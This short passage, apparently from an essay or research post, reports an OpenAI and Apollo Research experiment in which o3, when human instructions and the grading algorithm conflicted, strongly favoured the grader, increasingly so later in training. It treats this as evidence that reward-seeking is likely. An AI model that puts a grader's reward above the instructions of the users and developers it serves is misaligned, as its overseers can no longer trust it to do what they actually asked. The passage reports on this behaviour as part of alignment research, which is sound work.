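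OpenAI and Apollo Research examined what that tendency is aimed at in an experiment that Rogero also describes. They trained o3 on statements about what users and developers preferred and what the grading algorithm would reward, then tested it when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so later in training. This supports Turner's revised view of how likely reward-seeking is.
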